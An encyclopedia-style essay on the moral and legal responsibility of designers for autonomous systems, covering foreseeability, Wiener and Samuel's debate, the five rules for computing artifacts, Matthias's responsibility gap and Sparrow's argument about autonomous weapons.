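# Designers' duty to anticipate the consequences of delegating control to autonomous systems

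## What it means to hand control to a machine, and what a duty to anticipate is

The duty to anticipate is the obligation to find out, before and during use, what harm an autonomous system may do, and to act on the findings. It falls mainly on the people and companies that design such systems. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one, such as a driverless car, a share-trading program or a robot that carries groceries along a pavement. Most writers on the subject accept that designers have some duty to anticipate, but they disagree about how far it extends, largely because designers often build these systems to handle situations that nobody has listed in advance, and so cannot list the systems' responses either.

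People usually hand over control to get a better result than they could achieve themselves. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, quote the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who sees a paradox in this. Someone who wants more control over traffic safety has to give up control of the car, because software drives it better.

### Three machines

Delegating control means letting a system make and carry out decisions that a person would otherwise make or approve. A household thermostat is one of the simplest examples. The occupant picks a temperature, and the device switches the boiler on when the room falls below it and off when the room is warm. The designer specified both actions and the condition for each. A contact can still stick and overheat a nursery, but few things can go wrong.

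An aircraft autopilot has more latitude. The crew select a heading, an altitude or a whole route, and the autopilot continuously moves the control surfaces to hold it. Nobody approves the individual corrections, and the designers never considered them one by one. The designers chose the rule that produces the corrections, and they can calculate or simulate its effects across the speeds, weights and weather they expect the aircraft to meet. The crew still choose the goal, watch the instruments and can disconnect the autopilot.

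A software agent is usually a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. The user gives it little more than a goal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who asks for help writing a great conference paper. An ideal agent would split the request into searching for highly cited papers, searching for material on the topic and drafting an outline, then do each without direct human intervention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Each pass depends on the results of the last, so neither the designer nor the user specifies the sequence of steps in advance. Instructions in ordinary language are also vague, so users delegate considerable authority over how to do the task as well as the task itself, as *Babysitting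 AI Agents* (2026) points out.

The share of decisions that no person made beforehand grows as we move from thermostats to AI agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it on a scale that starts with systems that can act only as their principal dictates. The EU's AI Act also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, defining the systems it covers as machines with "varying levels of autonomy" (quoted in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024).

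The degree of control delegated to a system may differ in practice from what was planned. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The doctor makes the final decision, which puts the program at the low end of the paper's scale. But a busy doctor may come to accept the recommendations without checking them, and the hospital will then have delegated more than it meant to.

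The designer also partly decides how much freedom a system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from capability, since a developer can vary how far the same model with the same tools runs without its user. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the paper's five levels, the user at the second-highest has to step in only when the agent cannot get past an obstacle. At the highest, the user only observes, so a designer who picks that level has decided that no one will catch a mistake before it takes effect.

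Whether anyone can undo a mistake also matters. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) contrast drafting an email with sending one, and call for stricter limits on authority for irreversible acts such as executing a trade or deleting a database. On that reasoning, two agents with equal freedom can require very different amounts of foresight from their designers.

### Designers, deployers and users

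A designer is any person or company that designs, trains or builds an autonomous system, including what the law calls a manufacturer, developer or provider. A deployer is the person or organisation that puts a finished system into use in a particular setting. A user gives the system its tasks or relies on its output from day to day. In the sepsis case, the team that built the program is the designer, a hospital that installed it would be the deployer, and the doctor at the bedside is the user.

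One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a bank builds a trading program for its own desk. Several organisations can also share a role. If one company trains a language model and another writes the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and connects it to its tools, both are designers of the resulting agent.

Some writers would count the machine among the responsible parties. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues treat responsibility as a social role that people and machines can share, though they leave the ultimate responsibility with the humans who create, deploy and regulate the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Deborah Johnson objects to a related proposal on the grounds that treating computers as moral agents draws attention away from the people who make and use them. The argument over foresight is about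 those people either way, since only they can decide to look for a hazard before release.

### Responsibility before and after the harm

Being "responsible" can mean having a duty to prevent harm (the forward-looking sense) or deserving blame, or owing compensation, for harm already done (the backward-looking sense). Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, note that philosophers have written mostly about the backward-looking sense, often because they worry about blaming people unfairly.

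Van de Poel and Sand explain the forward-looking sense of responsibility with the example of a public transport company. Its director has a responsibility to see to it that passengers travel safely, and so must hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. Following the philosopher Robert Goodin, they take "seeing to it" to mean making sure that some process is at work that will bring the result about, checking from time to time that it still works, and changing it when it doesn't. If a storm then overturns a bus, the director may still have done everything the responsibility required. But a director who skips inspections for a year has failed in the duty even if every passenger gets home safely.

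The duty to anticipate is a forward-looking responsibility of this sort. Before release, designers usually fulfill it through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Goodin's later steps continue after release, so the duty also covers the period of use.

Backward-looking responsibility comes in several kinds, and a person can bear one without another. In another of van de Poel and Sand's examples, you suddenly slap the person you are talking to. That person may fairly demand an explanation, which makes you accountable. If a seizure caused the slap, you are not to blame, but you may still have to call a doctor for the person you hurt. This obligation to put things right is liability. H. L. A. Hart tied moral liability to blame, while Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm can sometimes be enough.

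The law makes a similar distinction. Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Courts judge that care by what a reasonable person would have done, so a designer who honestly tried their best can still be negligent.

Strict liability is a legal duty to compensate regardless of fault. A driver is normally liable only for careless driving, but someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for the injuries the blasting causes, however careful the work was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) uses these examples to distinguish strict liability from liability based on fault.

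### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. As Burton and colleagues state them, the person must have had relevant control over the action and relevant knowledge of the action and its likely consequences.

On the account that van de Poel and Sand adopt from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person has control, roughly, if the action came from their own capacity to respond to reasons and the outcome depended on the action in the right way. This does not require power over every detail. Designers can meet both conditions for much of what their machines do, since a different design would have behaved differently. They meet them less clearly when a machine keeps learning after release. Writers who speak of a responsibility gap, a supposed situation in which a machine does harm and nobody can justly be blamed, think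 that such machines can prevent both conditions from being met.

The knowledge condition has an important exception for people who should have known. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) starts from the ordinary intuition that a hotel guest who turns on the light and causes a short circuit is not to blame, because the guest could not have known that would happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a fitness-centre employee, John, who presses what he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. John did not know either, but if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers hold that his ignorance would not fully excuse him, because he ought to have informed himself. Similarly, the duty to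 anticipate determines when ignorance excuses designers.

Michael Zimmerman and others have argued that this exception is far narrower than it looks. Nobody can choose directly what to believe, so if John is to blame for his ignorance, he must be to blame for something he did earlier, such as discarding the booklet. But he is to blame for that only if he was aware, as he threw the booklet away, that he was doing wrong and might be leaving himself ignorant of something that mattered. If he wasn't, we have to look for a blameworthy act earlier still, and for most careless people we may never find one.

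Critics of the view that blame requires conscious awareness say it excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the babysitter wasn't thinking of the allergy at the time. Critics add that under such a rule people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. This objection is especially strong for companies, which can decide how much testing to pay for. If only conscious wrongdoing counted, a designer who commissioned no hazard analysis would be safer from blame than one who commissioned a thorough analysis and misjudged the results.

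### What a designer can foresee

Take an invented example, with invented figures. A company designs pavement delivery robots and a supermarket chain deploys them. The fleet makes 50,000 trips a day and has one harmful collision per 100,000 trips. That is one collision every two days, or about 182 a year:

50,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = 182.5

If the collisions are independent, the yearly total should fall between roughly 155 and 210 in nineteen years out of twenty. The designer can therefore foresee the total fairly well, but not which trips will end in a collision, since any given trip has a 99.999 per cent chance of harming nobody.

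These collisions are foreseeable in kind because the designer can expect harm of this general type without knowing when, where or how it will happen. Harm is foreseeable in particular when the designer can expect the specific occurrence. Suppose one robot's brakes failed on wet slopes in tests, and the robot is scheduled to go down a steep ramp outside a school tomorrow, when rain is forecast. Other harm is not foreseeable even in kind. For example, dust from the robots' wheels might be found ten years later to contain a poison that no toxicologist had reason to suspect when the company chose the material. Van de Poel and Sand allow for such cases when they write that people cannot discover some technological risks before they have occurred.

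The line between the last two grades depends on how broadly one describes the harm. "Somebody gets hurt" covers any injury, including harm from the wheel dust, but even a diligent designer might not foresee that "a cyclist swerves round a stationary robot at dusk and hits a bollard". Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's beliefs about a harm must be for that person to be blamed for it. In the treadmill case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others hold that he need only have believed that someone might be harmed.

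A designer can act on foresight in kind, even though it will not save any identifiable pedestrian. A better braking system that cut the rate to one collision per 200,000 trips would prevent about 91 collisions a year, though nobody would learn which ones. No affordable change is likely to bring the figure to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* notes that some level of injury becomes inevitable when an activity is carried out on a large scale, and that societies permit cars and lorries knowing that people will die. The designer must likewise decide whether to release the robots knowing that people will get hurt.

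There are five main views of what designers owe in such a position:

- Designers answer for what their machines do, because they chose to build them and release them.
- When a machine acts in ways that nobody could predict or control, no one can justly take the blame for the harm it does.
- Designers are at fault only for harm that they could have foreseen.
- Designers should pay for the harm their machines cause even if they could not have foreseen it.
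- People should not delegate control to a machine at all where they cannot anticipate the effects.

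## The view that designers answer for what their machines do

An early argument over who must answer for self-directed machines appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and may be dangerous when they do. His main example was a program that learned to play checkers. Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, replied four months later that Wiener had misunderstood what machines are, but both men held people responsible for what machines do.

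### Wiener's argument from checkers

The simplest game-playing programs give each possible move a score. The programmer picks some features of the position, such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move them, and gives each a weight. With two features, the score might be:

score = (piece weight × pieces gained) + (mobility weight × available moves gained)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece is worth 10 points and an available move is worth 1. A capture that gains one piece but leaves the program with five fewer available moves scores 10 − 5 = 5. A move that changes neither feature scores 0, so the program chooses the capture.

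A learning program also reviews the games it has played and adjusts the weights to fit the ones it won. If it raises the mobility weight to 3, the same capture scores 10 − 15 = −5, and the program no longer makes it. The programmer chose the features and wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights, but never wrote an instruction to avoid that capture.

According to Wiener, checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most used the same strategy from the first move to the last. But their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and he concluded that they had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

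He accepted that people may well be able to understand any machine they build, but he thought they might do so only long after it had finished its task. Similarly, a car may already have hit a wall by the time its driver reacts.

A designer has to supply a warning as well as an off switch, because an operator may be able to stop a machine without knowing that it is time to do so. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

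Two of Wiener's examples concern the goal people give a machine. In one, somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes far more bottles than the owner can sell, and the unsold stock bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

In the other example, a learning machine decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its designers have to train it on a war game, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its own survival.

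A designer can foresee the kind of harm either machine might cause by examining its goal, even without being able to predict or follow the steps the machine takes. The factory owner, for example, could have noticed that "as many bottles as possible" takes no account of sales.

Wiener wanted people to think before they switched a machine on. If it acts too fast to stop and its effects are irrevocable, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also called on everyone who puts new powers to use, not only designers, to examine with "the full strength of our imagination" where new techniques may lead.

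### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that the intentions it seems to show are those its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Wiener had already described this idea in almost the same words in May and rejected it as a mistake of "the man in the street".

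Samuel and Wiener could have agreed on every fact about the declined capture. Samuel would have pointed out that he had written the procedure that produced the new weights, and Wiener would have replied that Samuel did not know what those weights would be.

Wiener and Samuel started from opposite premises but reached much the same conclusion, that people are responsible for what machines do. Wiener thought machines could outrun their designers' understanding, so people must take care beforehand because they may get no later chance. Samuel thought any fault in the result was a human fault, since machines only carry out what people put into them. More than twenty years later, Samuel (1981) was still complaining that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

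Samuel and Wiener differed more over how worried to be. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and thought that machines ought, in justice, to take over some problems that then required human intelligence. The disagreement also affects what a careful designer would do. Designers who accept Samuel's premise might hope to find the hazards by checking their own instructions, while those who accept Wiener's must also study how the machine behaves, because they can't learn everything from the instructions in time.

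### Systems that designers train

Samuel's premise combines a claim about causes with a claim about intentions. The causal claim is that everything a machine does comes from what people put into it. This holds up fairly well even for systems that designers train rather than program rule by rule.

To train a language model, for example, a company chooses a body of text, the structure of the network and a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) describes a procedure called teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word from the real preceding words in the text instead of from its own earlier guesses. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, to improve the predictions. People chose or collected everything used in this training, although users add material of their own once the model is in use.

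Samuel's claim about intentions is much weaker. Suppose a company trains a model on posts from a technical forum, and the model picks up a habit of sneering at beginners. The habit was in the data, so in Samuel's sense somebody put it in. But the company did not want it and may not know about it. Samuel could call it a subsidiary intention, because it follows from the data by rules the company specified. The phrase would then cover anything a program does short of a malfunction, and we could no longer infer from it what the programmer wanted or knew.

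Samuel also seems to assume that an apparent intention must belong either to the machine or to its programmer. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* partly supports his doubts about the machine. It argues that holding an agent responsible means treating an action as something the agent can answer for, justify or repudiate, so the agent's states must mean something to the agent itself, not only to people who interpret its behaviour. If a language model has no such states, it cannot be held responsible for the sneering. But it doesn't follow that the company meant the model to sneer, because perhaps nobody did.

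This matters less to designers' responsibility than Samuel's wording suggests. No engineer intends a thermostat's contact to stick, and Samuel made an exception for malfunctions. But an engineer who chose a cheap contact known to stick is still responsible for the overheated nursery.

A safer basis for responsibility is that people made the machine and released it. A text from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, makes roughly this argument. It notes that "artificial" means made through a human process, so humans are responsible for an artificial intelligence by default. But this applies to humans in general, so it doesn't settle whether we should question the company that trained the model, the company that built an agent around it or the business that put the agent to work.

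### An agent that rewrites its own rules

The view is harder to defend when a machine keeps changing after its designer releases it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They were responding to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

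Floridi and Sanders relied on the idea of a level of abstraction, a choice of which features of a thing to observe. A passenger describes a lift by its buttons and floors, while a mechanic describes it by its motor, cable and control circuit. Both descriptions are correct, but they support different conclusions about why the lift has stopped.

Grodzinsky and colleagues distinguish the user's view of an artificial agent, which they call LoA1, from the designer's view, LoA2. A program may seem to a user to make its own decisions, but the designer can also see how it works.

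Grodzinsky and colleagues then consider the table that controls the agent. In a very simple case, each row would pair a situation with a response, such as braking when a pedestrian is ahead. If the agent cannot modify the table, the table already contains every response the agent will ever make. A user might not be able to tell the agent from a person, but the difference is plain at the designer's level of abstraction (LoA2). They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

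Some agents can change the table themselves. A delivery robot might find that pedestrians usually step aside, and so replace "brake" with "slow down". The designer neither wrote nor approved the new row. In the extreme case, the agent can modify the whole table, and may also be able to learn and form intentions well enough to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that even then the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility".

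The designer's decisions help to explain why. The designer wrote the robot's starting table, let the robot edit it, chose not to lock the row about braking and then decided that the robot was ready for the pavement. The new row would not exist without those decisions, and the designer could have made them differently.

Self-modification also weakens the evidence from testing, because the results may no longer apply once the robot has changed its table. A designer who knows this has a reason to lock the rows that protect people, or to build a robot that does not edit itself. On this view, the designer must also answer for the agent's freedom to change.

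The change from "full" to "strong" responsibility seems to be a concession. One natural reading is that other people, such as a deployer who gives the robot its later experience, may share the responsibility.

However, a fixed table can still be unpredictable. If a company stops adjusting a language model's numbers before release, it has in effect shipped an unmodifiable table, though one far too large for anyone to write out or read. The 2008 argument would then make the company fully responsible for responses it could not list. The argument bases responsibility on who made the agent and depends very little on what the maker could foresee.

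### Five rules for computing artifacts

Foresight has a much larger place in "The Rules", a set of principles that *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) presents and discusses. The Rules grew out of a meeting in early 2010, and by 2012 more than 50 people from nine countries had signed them. The Rules belong to no professional body, and both users and engineers can sign them.

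A computing artifact is, roughly, anything that runs a program. The sociotechnical system around it includes the people, laws, customs and infrastructure that make its use possible. In version 27 the five rules are, in substance:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who design, develop, deploy or knowingly use it as part of a sociotechnical system.
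2. Shared responsibility is not a zero-sum game. A person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved. Each person is answerable for the artifact's behaviour, and for its effects after deployment, as far as that person could reasonably foresee them.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can design, develop, deploy or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical systems in which it operates.
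5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or those systems, whether explicitly or implicitly.

The second rule addresses what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of saying who was responsible for what when many people contributed to a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor investigation of accident reports, any one of which might not have killed anyone on its own.

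Under Rule 2, someone who skimped on testing answers for that however many colleagues also made mistakes. If responsibility were a fixed quantity, a company could reduce each person's share by hiring more people. Twenty people who shared equally in a fatal design would each bear five per cent of the responsibility, and adding another twenty would halve that. Compensation is more like a fixed sum, because a victim's loss does not grow with the number of people who caused it, but the amount each person pays need not match their degree of fault.

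Rules 1 and 2 both limit responsibility for effects to the foreseeable ones, and Rule 2 bases that limit on what the particular person could reasonably foresee. An expert in braking systems is therefore responsible for more of a robot's effects than the colleague who designed its paintwork. The word "reasonably" and the effort that Rule 4 demands make it harder for designers to avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. A designer who never asks where the robots will run has broken Rule 4 even if no one has been hurt.

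That fourth rule covers much of the duty to anticipate consequences. A braking system that works perfectly on a test track may still be unsafe outside a school, and the designer will learn this only by studying the street as well as the robot.

What designers can foresee also changes as evidence comes in. Grodzinsky and colleagues stress how creators and users respond once an artifact is clearly causing a problem that nobody anticipated. After the first few reports of an injury, a company can no longer call the next similar one unforeseeable.

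They think that designers owe users a special duty of care, and they find it ironic that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even for software that people use as intended. A disclaimer may limit what a company has to pay, but nothing in the five rules lets it cancel moral responsibility. Users also have a duty to ask an artifact's creator before using it for a purpose the creator did not intend.

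### Answering for what one could not control

An obvious objection to this view is that it makes people answer for events they could not control, although control is one of the usual conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias has argued that makers of learning machines lack this control because they cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do.

Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) replies that any such gap in responsibility would come from human decisions to deploy machines without knowing how they will behave, not from the machines' complexity alone. People will understand at some level how the technology works, even if they cannot fully predict or directly control what it does in a given situation, so they must judge whether it is safe and reliable enough for the task. If they release it despite that uncertainty, they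 have chosen to trust a learning algorithm. If nobody is answerable afterwards, they have also chosen to do without practices that assign responsibility to people.

This is a good reply in the case of the pavement robots. The company controls their top speed, the quality of their brakes and whether it sells them at all. It cannot excuse the yearly total of collisions by pointing out that it did not control any individual collision.

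The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Batya Friedman's discussion of a real case in which a programmer was experimenting with a computer worm, a program that copies itself. He was free not to release it on the internet, but once he did, it replicated much faster than he had expected and got out of control. Because worms were relatively new, Friedman asks whether he was negligent if the consequences were truly unanticipated. The encyclopedia adds that we would not find that excuse satisfactory today, because worms have become familiar.

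The argument that designers are responsible because they chose to release a machine does not apply to everyone who helped to build it. An engineer may write one module and warn that the product is not ready, only for a manager to release it anyway. The engineer is still responsible for the module, but the manager made the decision to release. An engineer who gave no warning may also be responsible for staying silent. Treating the company as the designer reduces this problem but does not settle which of its employees deserve blame.

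Luck also raises a difficulty. Suppose two companies run the same tests, find the same small risk and release identical robots. One fleet kills a child and the other, by chance, kills nobody. Both companies had the same control and knowledge, so if blame depends only on these, they are equally to blame. The decision to release the robots can justify blaming a company for recklessness, but blaming the unlucky company more requires a further argument.

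The strength of the complaint depends on what "answer for" means. Technology and Society quotes with approval the position of Mamdani and Pitt that an agent's owner takes on responsibility for "all possible behavior" while the agent acts on the owner's behalf. If that meant blame, and we applied it to designers, the company would be to blame for the illnesses caused by its robots' wheels, even though no toxicologist had reason to suspect that the dust they shed was poisonous. That seems unfair, and the five rules do not require it, because they cover only foreseeable effects. But the company could still have a duty to explain to the victims what happened, warn everyone else exposed to the dust and change the wheels.

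A company that releases a learning machine is usually in a weaker position than the maker of those wheels. When it decides to release the machine, it knows the machine may do things the company has not predicted, even though it may not know which harm will occur.

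## The view that unpredictable machines leave no one responsible

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He knew that people choose to build and sell learning machines, but denied that this choice makes it fair to blame them for whatever the machines later do. He was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, and he treated moral blame and legal liability together.

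### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary devices. A maker passes control of a device to its operator by describing in the manual what it will do in normal use. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a NASA technician is steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, we do not blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

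He argues that learning machines will make such cases much more common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a machine does unless they can predict it.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns in use can predict what it will do in a given situation.
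4. So neither has enough control over what it does in that situation.
5. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for the harm that results.

One of Matthias's examples is a learning lift system in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing her or him to miss a meeting at great financial cost. The maker may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimize overall waiting time. But because the lifts have been adjusting their own settings to the building's traffic, the maker could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias concludes that the maker is not responsible for it.

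His other well-known example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. It could learn words and new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns to save its battery by galloping. It gallops into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether we should blame the maker, the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he thought this unrealistic because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration.

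### How the programmer loses control

The third premise depends on how engineers build machines, so Matthias defends it by going through the main methods. In ordinary code, the programmer specifies every statement. Anyone competent can inspect the program and correct its errors, which are always the programmer's.

Expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, take away a little of this control. The programmer may not know in what order the system will search for a conclusion. But people can still read the facts and rules and correct them.

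A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts. Its designers can find out what it does only by testing it, and they cannot inspect the weights to see what it has failed to learn.

Testing becomes less useful when a machine learns while in use, as it does with the robot that edits its own table. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Lifts controlled this way, for example, should learn to wait at the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and unlearn this when the conference ends. They can do this only by trial and error, so the designer has to permit some errors.

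Genetic programming gives the designer even less control than a neural network does. The designer of a neural network chooses its structure and decides what its inputs and outputs mean. In genetic programming, the computer generates many candidate programs, discards those that do badly and recombines the rest until one performs the task. The designer may be unable to check the resulting code for errors.

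Finally, an agent that moves around the internet or another planet acts where its designer cannot see it. The designer may learn of a fault only when it is too late to step in.

Matthias describes this as a change from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". As the designer's influence on the machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings, including everyone who uses it, grows. His case is strongest for machines that learn in use. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf also singled out this feature when they asked whether an agent can modify its own table. A network that has stopped learning may be just as unreadable, but its designers can test the same version they release.

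### Two footnotes

In his footnotes, Matthias concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts if the manual does not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also concedes that people can predict the influence of a machine's surroundings statistically. They might know, for example, that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance. But he says this does not help settle responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors.

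Critics can use the first concession against the fifth step of his argument. A maker fully controls whether to sell, and can write a proper warning only by finding out what sorts of harm to warn about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue similarly in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that we can legitimately blame a manager for putting a car on public roads while well aware that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less say in that decision.

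The second concession weakens the premise that control requires prediction. Suppose the lifts can save 40 people in the lobby one minute each by leaving one person upstairs for another 30 minutes. Total waiting time falls by 40 − 30 = 10 minutes, so a system that minimises the total will leave that person there. The maker can foresee this kind of harm from the goal alone, without knowing who will be waiting or when, and could prevent most of it with a fixed rule that no call may wait longer than five minutes. Likewise, Sony could limit the dog's speed without foreseeing the gallop.

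Another of Matthias's examples supports the critics. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. When in doubt, it reports cancer, because its programmer preferred false alarms to missed tumours. Matthias says the programmer chose correctly. But the programmer was choosing between two rates of error, without knowing which patients the program would misdiagnose. If we can approve of such a choice, a programmer who carelessly made the opposite one would seem to deserve blame.

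Matthias is still right that an error rate does not by itself show that anybody did wrong. A lift maker may cap the waiting time, test the system thoroughly and warn the buyer, and a passenger may still be harmed. The concessions show that makers can be responsible for what a learning machine does, but not that someone is always to blame.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Matthias says little about whether the machine itself could be responsible, but Sparrow (2007) considers this at length in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There is no targeting error, and the aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

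Sparrow first considers the programmers. They are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, an autonomous weapon can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

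The commanding officer is the next candidate. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow allows that the same may be true of a merely unpredictable weapon. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does. He compares robot weapons to child soldiers, who make enough decisions of their own to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to answer for what they do.

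Sparrow then adds the premise that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". He concludes that deploying such weapons would be wrong. In treaty talks, governments have since taken up the question of whether they should be deployed.

Sparrow's argument requires a more sophisticated machine than Matthias's, which requires only an unpredictable one. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine acts on something like its own beliefs and values, and he admits that he cannot say exactly when a machine reaches that point.

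Replies to Sparrow have disputed both his list of who might be responsible and his premise about war. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for what the robots do. This usefully corrects Sparrow's method of ruling out one candidate at a time, since several people may each be partly responsible.

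In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) questions the premise about war. The usual rules for conduct in war require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available. An army could follow all three even if no one were responsible for what its weapons did. Königs adds that a government can show respect for the dead in other ways, such as building monuments. This last suggestion is weak, because Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, and they cannot learn that from a monument. But a government could explain the death to them without finding anyone to blame.

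### Answering without being to blame

Explanations of this kind are central to Johnson's reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). She understands responsibility mainly as accountability, which depends on shared expectations that people create and can change.

Like Technology and Society, Johnson holds that a responsibility gap could arise only if people chose both to use machines that nobody can control and to hold nobody responsible for them. Neither choice follows from the technology, because funders, regulators, engineers and the public all influence what companies build. In 2012, for instance, a US Department of Defense report suggested that the military would put less emphasis on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions. Johnson also favors keeping humans responsible because it puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

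This shows that designers can be held accountable for their machines, but Matthias asked whether blaming them would be just. A society could also hold weather forecasters accountable for storms, and they would not deserve it. Johnson could reply that engineers, unlike forecasters, helped to make the thing that did the damage. She reports an argument by Nagenborg and colleagues that engineers' profession makes them responsible for dangerous products, even ones they cannot control.

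Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, thinks that appeals to professional codes, including the five rules for computing artifacts, sidestep the problem. On this view, the codes ensure that somebody answers for the harm, but don't explain why it should be computing professionals, except that they are well placed to do something about it. Goetze accepts that designers may not be to blame but argues that they must take responsibility anyway.

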